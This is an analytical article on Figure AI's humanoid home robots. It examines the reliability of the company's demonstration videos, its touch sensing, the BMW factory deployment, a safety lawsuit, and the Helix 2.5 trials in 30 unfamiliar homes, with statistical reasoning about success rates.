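A 600-gram ceramic dinner plate weighs about 6 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.5 when the plate is dry, the robot needs to grip it with 6 newtons of force. If soapy water reduces the coefficient to 0.15, the robot needs 20 newtons. A 150-gram plastic plate needs 1.5 newtons dry and 5 wet, so even when wet it needs less force than the dry ceramic plate. These values are illustrative, and a plate held by its edge needs a stronger grip because it also tends to rotate.

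A robot has to grip a wine glass hard enough to keep it from slipping but not so hard that it cracks, so it can't safely use a firm grip on everything. In September 2025, Figure named slippery and fragile items among the difficulties of loading a dishwasher, and added that every load is different.

People solve this largely by touch, which is the basis of Brooks's argument that today's humanoids won't become dexterous. He notes that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had already found ways to record each signal and keep the parts that matter. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out how far they could compress a voice before a listener stopped understanding it. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording, storing and playing back touch. A robot that learns from videos of hands therefore lacks data on much of what the hands were responding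 to.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

She did light the match without touch, though, so the experiment is better evidence that touch makes people faster than that they need it. Physical Intelligence's robots also spread peanut butter without force sensors. When a reader asked about slower robots, Brooks replied that speed wasn't his point and that current approaches wouldn't learn the tasks at all. The match experiment doesn't support that much stronger claim.

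Helix 02 addresses one part of Brooks's criticism. He had described Figure as betting on vision alone, but four months later the company showed policies that, by its own account, depended on fingertip sensors. Figure advertises that these sensors can detect forces as small as three grams, but a robot losing its grip on a wet plate also needs to feel the plate start to slide. People have nerve endings in their fingers that detect the tiny vibrations of a slip, and Figure hasn't said whether its sensors can do the same. It also didn't describe any touch sensors away from the fingertips, although the robot shuts drawers with its hip.

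Training data is still a problem even with the sensors. According to TBPN Digest, Adcock said training data has to match what Helix senses and does, which rules out generic recordings of people. So the touch data probably has to come from robots or from people wearing special equipment, and data from either source is much scarcer than video.

### Children, pets and falls

Household robots can also hurt people by making mistakes that even perfect balance and grip would not prevent. In a Harper's article excerpted in Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025), the journalist James Vincent imagined asking a robot for a cup of tea and having it pour boiling water into a baby's cup.

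Falls are a more basic danger. Humanoids use powerful motors to make the fast corrections that keep them upright, and if one falls, its legs can swing freely with that energy. Brooks calculates that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy, so a small humanoid is a poor guide to the danger of a full-sized one. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized robot while it is walking. Many kitchens are too small for that, and toddlers and dogs can't be expected to keep their distance.

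A dog would also test Helix 02's design. System 0 receives no images, so System 1 has to detect the dog and change the robot's steps. A stack of bowls in the robot's arms could block the head camera's view of the floor, and the palm cameras would be facing the bowls.

Robert Gruendel, who had led Figure's safety work, sued the company in November 2025, claiming that it had dismissed him for warning that its robots could fracture a human skull. He also said that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gouge about 0.6 centimetres deep in a refrigerator's steel door, KMJournal reported. According to the lawsuit, as described in Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, Figure's robots couldn't reliably detect people as the company turned towards homes, and they hadn't completed the safety certifications they needed to work autonomously. Figure said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would refute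 the allegations in court, according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning*. The lawsuit is one side's account, and the dishwasher video provides no evidence for or against it.

### The odds of 61 actions in a row

The missing error rate matters because small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If each action succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing all 61 is *p*⁶¹, which is about 4% when *p* is 95%, 54% when it is 99% and 94% when it is 99.9%. In a household that runs the dishwasher every day, a robot with a 54% success rate would fail on about 168 days a year, and one with a 94% success rate on about 22.

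Recovery from errors changes this a great deal. Suppose that a fraction *r* of failures leave things in a state where the robot can notice the problem and try once more, with the same chance of success. The chance of getting through each action becomes:

p′ = p + (1 − p) × r × p

| Success per action at first try | No recovery | Second try after 40% of failures | Second try after 80% of failures |
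|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 15% | 48% |
| 99% | 54% | 69% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 96% | 99% |

Plastic dishes also make recovery easier, because a robot can pick up a plastic bowl it drops on the counter but would have to deal with broken pieces if it dropped a glass. Replacing plastic dishes with glass ones could therefore lower *r* as well as *p*. If *r* fell from 80% to 40%, a robot that gets 95% of actions right would see its chance of finishing drop from 48% to 15%. Figure mentions "implicit error recovery" in the video but doesn't say how often it works.

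A robot's actions don't succeed or fail independently. A badly placed plate gets in the way of the next one, and unfamiliar lighting may make every grasp less reliable. A robot could therefore work almost perfectly in one kitchen and fail nearly every time in the one next door, and its average success rate across the two would mislead both owners.

The number of takes matters even more than the error rate, because without it we can't estimate reliability from the video. Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration may be the one success in 100 attempts. Figure would have needed far fewer. A robot that got 95% of its actions right and never recovered from an error would have an even chance of a perfect run within 16 takes, and a 90% chance within 52. At four minutes each, 52 takes would require about three and a half hours of filming, plus the time to put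 the dishes back. A much better robot would probably have succeeded on the first take, but its video could look identical.

Even a success on the first take would have ruled out only a success rate below 5% for the whole task, by the usual statistical standard. That still allows for a robot that fails in nine runs out of ten. Ten successes in ten attempts would rule out rates below 74%. Ruling out rates below 95% would take 59 successes in a row, or about four hours of robot time. Figure could easily run that many trials, so it chose not to publish a rate, as is common in this industry.

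### The dispute over BMW

Viewers had to take Figure's word for so much that its earlier claims about BMW hurt its credibility. In February 2025, Adcock wrote of a "fleet" performing "end-to-end operations". BMW later told Fortune that only one Figure robot was working at the plant at any given time, lifting sheet-metal parts onto a fixture for welding. When that work moved into production hours, a single robot still did the same job. Adcock then posted a video that showed a second robot standing idle beside the first, and BMW wouldn't say what the second robot was for.

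Adcock accused Fortune of "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and said that Figure's lawyers would pursue remedies including defamation claims. No lawsuit has appeared publicly, according to The Mimic. Earlier, in March 2024, the independent journalist Jack Poulson took down an article after Figure's lawyers demanded that he remove what they called confidential information, as he recounted in *$2.6 billion AI-powered robotics company hired two law firms* (Poulson, 2024). That dispute was about secrecy rather than accuracy, but such threats make it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims.

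At a Bloomberg conference in June 2025, an interviewer asked Adcock whether the BMW arrangement was a pilot or had commercial value. He talked about the benefits of running robots every day but gave no details of the contract, according to Temkin (2025), in *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage*. Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics brought robots to the event, but Figure did not. Adcock called such events "a giant waste of time" and said the company showed its robots in videos. One big advantage of a live demonstration over a video is that the audience knows how many takes there were.

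Figure eventually reported in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment. BMW Group gave nearly the same totals in 2026, called the pilot a success and said the move from the laboratory to the factory had gone faster than expected. So the work was real, and the most suspicious reading of Fortune's article was wrong.

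But the totals don't support the word "fleet". At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks for one robot. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports two robots took part, which fits BMW's account if they took turns.

Figure also published its targets without saying whether it met them. The robot was supposed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, finish each cycle in 84 seconds and need no human intervention during a shift. The published totals give an average of about 150 seconds of running time for each set of three parts, although the robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the production line. The only weakness Figure identified was the forearm, which failed more often than any other part of the hardware.

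BMW's experience is evidence that Figure can move a skill from its laboratory to a customer's building, which is part of what the reporters asked about. But BMW's body shop was more orderly than most kitchens. The robot handled the same kinds of parts at the same fixture every day, and BMW had chosen the shop partly because it was already highly automated.

### What experts look for in a video

In June 2026 Jeremy Hsu of Ars Technica asked researchers how to judge robot videos. Dipam Patel, a doctoral candidate at Purdue University, suggested checking whether the company explicitly says the robot is completely autonomous, whether the robot is in a new environment or the one it trained in, and whether the video has been sped up. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley computer scientist and cofounder of Physical Intelligence, wanted "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real places. Figure's video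 meets only some of these standards.

| Check | What Figure disclosed about the dishwasher video |
|---|---|
| Explicit statement of full autonomy | Yes, and it ruled out teleoperation |
| New room or training room | Nothing |
| Playback speed | Apparently normal, since it describes a continuous task of four minutes |
| Large-scale evaluation | Nothing |

Patel treats an explicit statement as the minimum for taking a video seriously. It is still the company's word, but a former employee could contradict it, so Figure would be taking a risk if it were false. According to notes on *Moonshots EP 229*, Adcock showed the podcast's hosts more than four minutes of uncut autonomous operation in February. If the hosts watched this live, it is modest evidence that the January run wasn't a fluke, though Figure still chose the location.

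Levine gave the example of a robot that can pour a glass of wine. He asked whether it could pour from any bottle into any glass in any environment, and said this was much harder than a backflip in a stage demonstration. He works for a competitor, but his test would be as hard for his own company's robots as for Figure's. Figure tried something closer to this test in September 2026, when it put the next version of Helix to work in thirty homes.

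## What later tests in homes showed

Figure released two more Helix 02 videos of housework before it tested a robot in unfamiliar homes. In one, from March 2026, a robot tidied a living room. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* describes this as harder than most commercial work, because objects can be anywhere, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape as the robot handles them. These difficulties are real, but a company can reduce them all by choosing the room and what to leave on the floor.

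In May, two robots tidied a bedroom in under two minutes. According to Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, they opened doors, hung up clothes, put headphones on a stand, closed a book, used a pedal bin, pushed a chair under a desk and made the bed together. Both ran the same policy, with no shared planner and no messages between them. Figure believed this was the first time a single learned network had controlled several humanoids as they walked around and handled objects together.

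Figure wrote that each robot "infers its partner's intent" from its movements. A simpler explanation is that both had practised the same routine from the same starting positions, so each was in the right place at the right time and only had to correct for how the duvet fell. Figure could have tested this by making one robot pause halfway through or start on the wrong side of the bed.

One of the biggest criticisms of the Helix videos was that every demonstration took place in a well-lit showroom, according to Li Yuan's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (GeekPark, 2026). The critics were largely right about the rooms. 腾讯科技 reported in September that Helix 02 had learned from data collected in the places where it was going to work. There is less reason to suspect that the robot was replaying recorded joint movements, since a duvet falls differently each time and the robot would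 soon miss it. The order of the chores and the positions of the objects could still have been the same in every rehearsal.

Figure said that Helix 02 had learned the bedroom tasks "just by adding new data". Adding data this way is convenient for making videos but expensive for putting robots in millions of bedrooms.

### Thirty rented homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure introduced Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02. Adcock wrote on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was "doing tasks without any new training". The robot, still the Figure 03, had to put away toys in the living room, fold towels and make a bed.

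The robot had already trained for all three chores in other places. In *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, Park Jeonghwan (2026) explains that only the homes and the objects were new. Figure further trained one general model to produce three policies, one for each chore, and used the same three policies in all 30 homes.

Figure collected no training data in the homes. It obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately, then used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none of them had appeared in the training data for the chores. The sofas, beds and towel-folding surfaces belonged to the homes. Before each trial, people scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, dropped crumpled towels or messed up the bed.

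| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Without pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Towels | All four folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the top of the bed, with the duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
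| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure gave no credit for partly finished chores. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. A company that only wanted a high score would have chosen easier rules.

Figure's text gives the success rate without pretraining as 9%, but the counts in its chart work out to 8.3%. 爱范儿 reported a 522% improvement, which follows from the 9% rate. The improvement calculated from the counts is 577%, so the error made Figure's result look slightly worse.

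Nobody has named the people who scored the trials, and they were probably Figure's own staff. 爱范儿 describes the evaluation as blind, which presumably means the scorers didn't know which policy the robot was running. Blind scoring makes the comparison between policies more trustworthy, but it adds less to the credibility of the 56% itself, because the scorers would still have known they were judging a Figure robot.

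If the 420 trials were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. But Figure ran only four or five trials of each chore per home on average, and trials in the same home share the same bed, floor and lighting, so there is more uncertainty about how the robot would do in a typical home. GeekPark reported that the robot succeeded at least once in every home, but its success rate could still have varied widely between homes.

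### Why the toys had the lowest score

The robot finished the toy chore least often, but it wasn't necessarily worst at handling toys. It had to put away about 14 of them without leaving one behind, whereas it had only four towels to fold. If each item succeeds independently with the same probability, that probability is the success rate for the whole chore raised to the power of one over the number of items:

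toys: 0.40^(1/14) ≈ 94%

towels: 0.62^(1/4) ≈ 89%

By this estimate, the robot succeeded more often with a toy than with a towel. Without pretraining, its estimated success rate per toy is about 81%. Pretraining therefore cut the failure rate per toy by about two-thirds, enough to raise the success rate for the whole chore from 5% to 40%.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of how such a robot would do on a routine as long as January's dishwasher video. If picking up a toy and putting it in the basket count as two actions, each succeeds about 97% of the time. A robot with that success rate would complete 61 actions in a row in about 14% of attempts. Dishes are different from toys, so this is weak evidence about the kitchen, but it shows how machines of similar ability can produce both a flawless four-minute video and a 56% success rate.

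The 183 failures include unfinished chores, trials that ran out of time and trials that a person stopped for safety. An owner might forgive a robot that leaves a toy under the sofa, but not one that somebody has to stop before it hurts a child, so the number of safety stops would be more useful to a buyer than the overall failure rate.

Adcock also posted four hours of video from the homes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes footage in which the robot tidied a room in about 90 seconds, using a basket that a person handed to it. It missed the last object, then tried again from a different angle. Folding four towels took more than five minutes. At that speed, the 87 successful towel trials alone would take over seven hours, so the four hours of video are probably a selection.

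### More human data, and a different starting point

Figure attributes the improvement to Index, its collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people were contributing each week by the autumn, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second.

Helix 02 started from an existing vision-and-language model, while Helix 2.5 started from random numbers and learned from Index alone before Figure trained it on the three chores. For the comparison in the table, Figure trained a second model of the same design in the same way on the chores, but without Index.

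This is good evidence that Index helps, but the model without it was a weak baseline because it had no earlier training. Hu and colleagues' model had done better after general training on images and text, and better still after training on other robots. Figure could have learned more about how much Index helps by also testing a version of Helix 2.5 that started from a vision-and-language model, as Helix 02 had.

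Figure says that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index data used for pretraining. This is meant to show that the model learned from human activity in general rather than from many repeated examples of tasks such as folding towels. But 1.9% of such a large collection is still a lot of data. Index grew by about 50,000 hours a day (35 minutes per second), and 1.9% of that is more than 900 hours, compared with the roughly 500 hours in total that Figure used to train the first Helix.

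Figure also tested whether more human data would keep helping. It trained four models, each on twice as much Index data as the one before, and measured how well each predicted the robot's next action. The error fell smoothly with each doubling. Figure also predicted the fourth model's error from the first three, and was off by 0.54% of the total improvement across the four.

That forecast is impressive, but it concerns prediction error, and a robot can predict movements a little better without finishing more chores. Figure also kept the model the same size, so the experiment doesn't show what a larger one would do. The company is nevertheless betting on the trend, and has committed $3.5 billion to computing power from the cloud company Nscale, starting in the second half of 2027.

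### "Generalisation plus reliability"

GeekPark reported that two other robotics founders criticised the results almost immediately. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics and helped create ALOHA, a well-known system for teaching robots by teleoperation, pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time. He wrote that useful work equals generalisation plus reliability.

Zhao's company, which is developing a rival home robot, had reported a 99.1% success rate at folding clothes (778 of 785 attempts). Each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. At 99.1% per item, a robot would fold four items successfully about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Figure. The longer task therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Differences in the robots, fabrics and test locations may explain more.

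Nikolai Ensslen, who cofounded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoids, praised Figure for publishing a success rate but argued that it proved robots trained by imitation cannot generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place, so a robot that fails in 44% of trials has not generalised at all.

This definition doesn't distinguish between a robot that fails because the home is unfamiliar and one that drops things everywhere. Running the same policy in a room where it has trained would help separate the two. If Helix 2.5 scored 95% there, Ensslen would have a strong case that unfamiliar homes cause its failures, whereas a score of 60% would mean that the policy generalises well but is unreliable.

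Figure published something close to this comparison. For the same chore, a Helix 02 policy trained at the test site had about the same success rate as Helix 2.5 had in the 30 unfamiliar homes, although Helix 2.5 used half as much training data for the chore. This suggests that unfamiliar surroundings were no longer the main problem. The evidence is inconclusive, because Helix 02 is an older model and might have done worse than Helix 2.5 in any room.

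Li, the GeekPark writer, thought the 30 homes still looked much like 30 well-lit showrooms, but considered the results clear progress. The article also links the cool reception to OpenAI's recent model GPT-6, which can attempt a task it has never trained for, identify what went wrong and adjust. Some people in robotics now expect the same of a robot, and are no longer satisfied with one that has learned to imitate a wider range of human movements.

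### The questions from January

Figure's later tests answered some of the questions that reporters had asked in January, mostly for a newer model and for different chores.

| Question | What Figure has shown since | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 44% of trials failed with Helix 2.5 | For three chores, none of them in a kitchen |
| Number of attempts | 420 trials in September; still no number for the dishwasher video | For Helix 2.5 only |
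| New layouts | Successes in all 30 homes | Yes for Helix 2.5; Helix 02 needed data from the site |
| Fragile objects | A video of the robot handling glassware | In part |
| Clutter | Scattered toys, crumpled towels and unmade beds | In part |

The Decoder noted that Figure had given no error rate for the dishwasher routine, and Figure still hasn't published one. The nearest substitute is the comparison between Helix 02 and Helix 2.5. If Helix 02 roughly matched Helix 2.5 at a site where it had trained, its success rate there was between 40% and 67%, depending on the chore. The success rate for the dishwasher routine could have been higher or lower.

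Soon after the January release, Zhao asked why Figure had shown only plastic dishes, and Adcock responded with a video of the robot handling glass. The video shows that the robot can hold a glass but not how often it breaks one, and none of the three chores in September involved anything as fragile as a wine glass.

The September trials tested clutter in a limited way, since Figure chose the toys and they all belonged in the same basket. In a real living room, the robot would have to decide whether a sheet of paper was rubbish or somebody's homework, and where to put a phone charger. According to Park Jeonghwan's post, the homes differed in furniture, floors, lighting, bed heights and the space around the beds. The post's list did not include people or pets moving around the room.

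Bit Rebels had asked about battery life. Fox now gives the Figure 03's official running time as five hours, though it might be shorter during heavy housework.

Tangermann's question about a messier kitchen is still unanswered. Figure rented 30 homes, most of which presumably had a dishwasher, but published no trials in their kitchens. The September results make it more likely that a Figure robot could learn to load a stranger's dishwasher, but nobody outside the company knows how often it would succeed.

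### An apple on a table

At the TomorrowX summit on 18 November, Elon Musk said that most humanoid demonstrations so far had been staged and preprogrammed, and that the robots could not do arbitrary tasks by themselves in unfamiliar places. For example, he said, a robot told to pick up an apple might fail to find it if somebody moved the table.

Adcock posted a 41-second reply on X on 23 November. 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026) describes a Figure 03 picking up an apple from a table when asked and putting it back. A person then moves the table and asks again, and the robot walks to it and picks up the apple. Adcock called the performance "zero shot and fully autonomous".

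Whether this met the challenge depends on when the table was supposed to move, and Marius Müller of Notebookcheck pointed out that Musk hadn't said whether the robot should already be in motion. In Adcock's video the table moves between two requests, so a robot could pass by looking only at the start of each attempt. If somebody moved the table during the reach, the robot would have to keep watching the apple and correct its movement. Helix 02's design should allow this, because camera images go to the same network that controls the arms. A video of this harder test would have been more convincing and taken no longer to film.

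NVIDIA's G1 had already walked to a table and picked up an apple, so that was not new either. The G1 had trained on demonstrations of the task, while Adcock says his robot had no specific training for the scene in the video. But he showed only one attempt, whereas NVIDIA kept a count of its robot's attempts.

The video refutes Musk's example if he meant that no humanoid could find an apple after somebody moved the table. It has little bearing on his broader claim about arbitrary tasks in unfamiliar places, and 快科技 noted that 41 seconds of video was not enough to settle that claim or independently confirm that the robot was autonomous. The September trials are more relevant. The 237 successes are hard to reconcile with the idea that the robots only follow prepared movements, but the 183 failures support Musk's doubts about how much they can do alone.

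Musk also had a commercial interest, since Tesla's Optimus competes with Figure's robots. He promised an Optimus demonstration within a month or two, without staging or preprogrammed movements. Müller found his criticism somewhat ironic, given Tesla's past demonstrations of supposedly autonomous robots. Tesla had not given the demonstration by early December, so neither company had tested its robot against the other's on the same task.

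### Home robots in early December

No one has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock dated 6 December. No court has tested Gruendel's claims about the robots' danger either. The profile also cites an October article in Forbes that described a wide gap between what the robots could do and what Adcock said they would do next.

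Adcock's predictions had become more ambitious. In early November he told employees that a new model, trained on Index, might be the first sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in robots, and called it "baby AGI". *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reported the remark enthusiastically but gave no success rate for the model. By then Index had 210,000 weekly contributors and was growing by 81 minutes every second, more than twice the earlier rate. Figure had also built its 1,000th Figure 03 and finished designing the Figure 04.

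In a *Moonshots* interview published on 16 November, Adcock said he hoped that a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, or by about May 2027, though he couldn't promise it. Wang, of Unitree, had said in August that a similar milestone was at least two to three years away.

The September results are closer to Wang's estimate. If the three chores succeed or fail independently, a robot running Helix 2.5 would complete all of them in one visit about 17% of the time, and the three together would take well under an hour. To meet Adcock's deadline, the robot would have to become much more reliable and do many more chores. The newer model may be more reliable, but outsiders can't judge that unless Figure publishes another set of trials.

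Consumers could not yet buy a Figure robot. Adcock said that the company would offer one only after proving it was safe and reliable, and that households would probably lease it.
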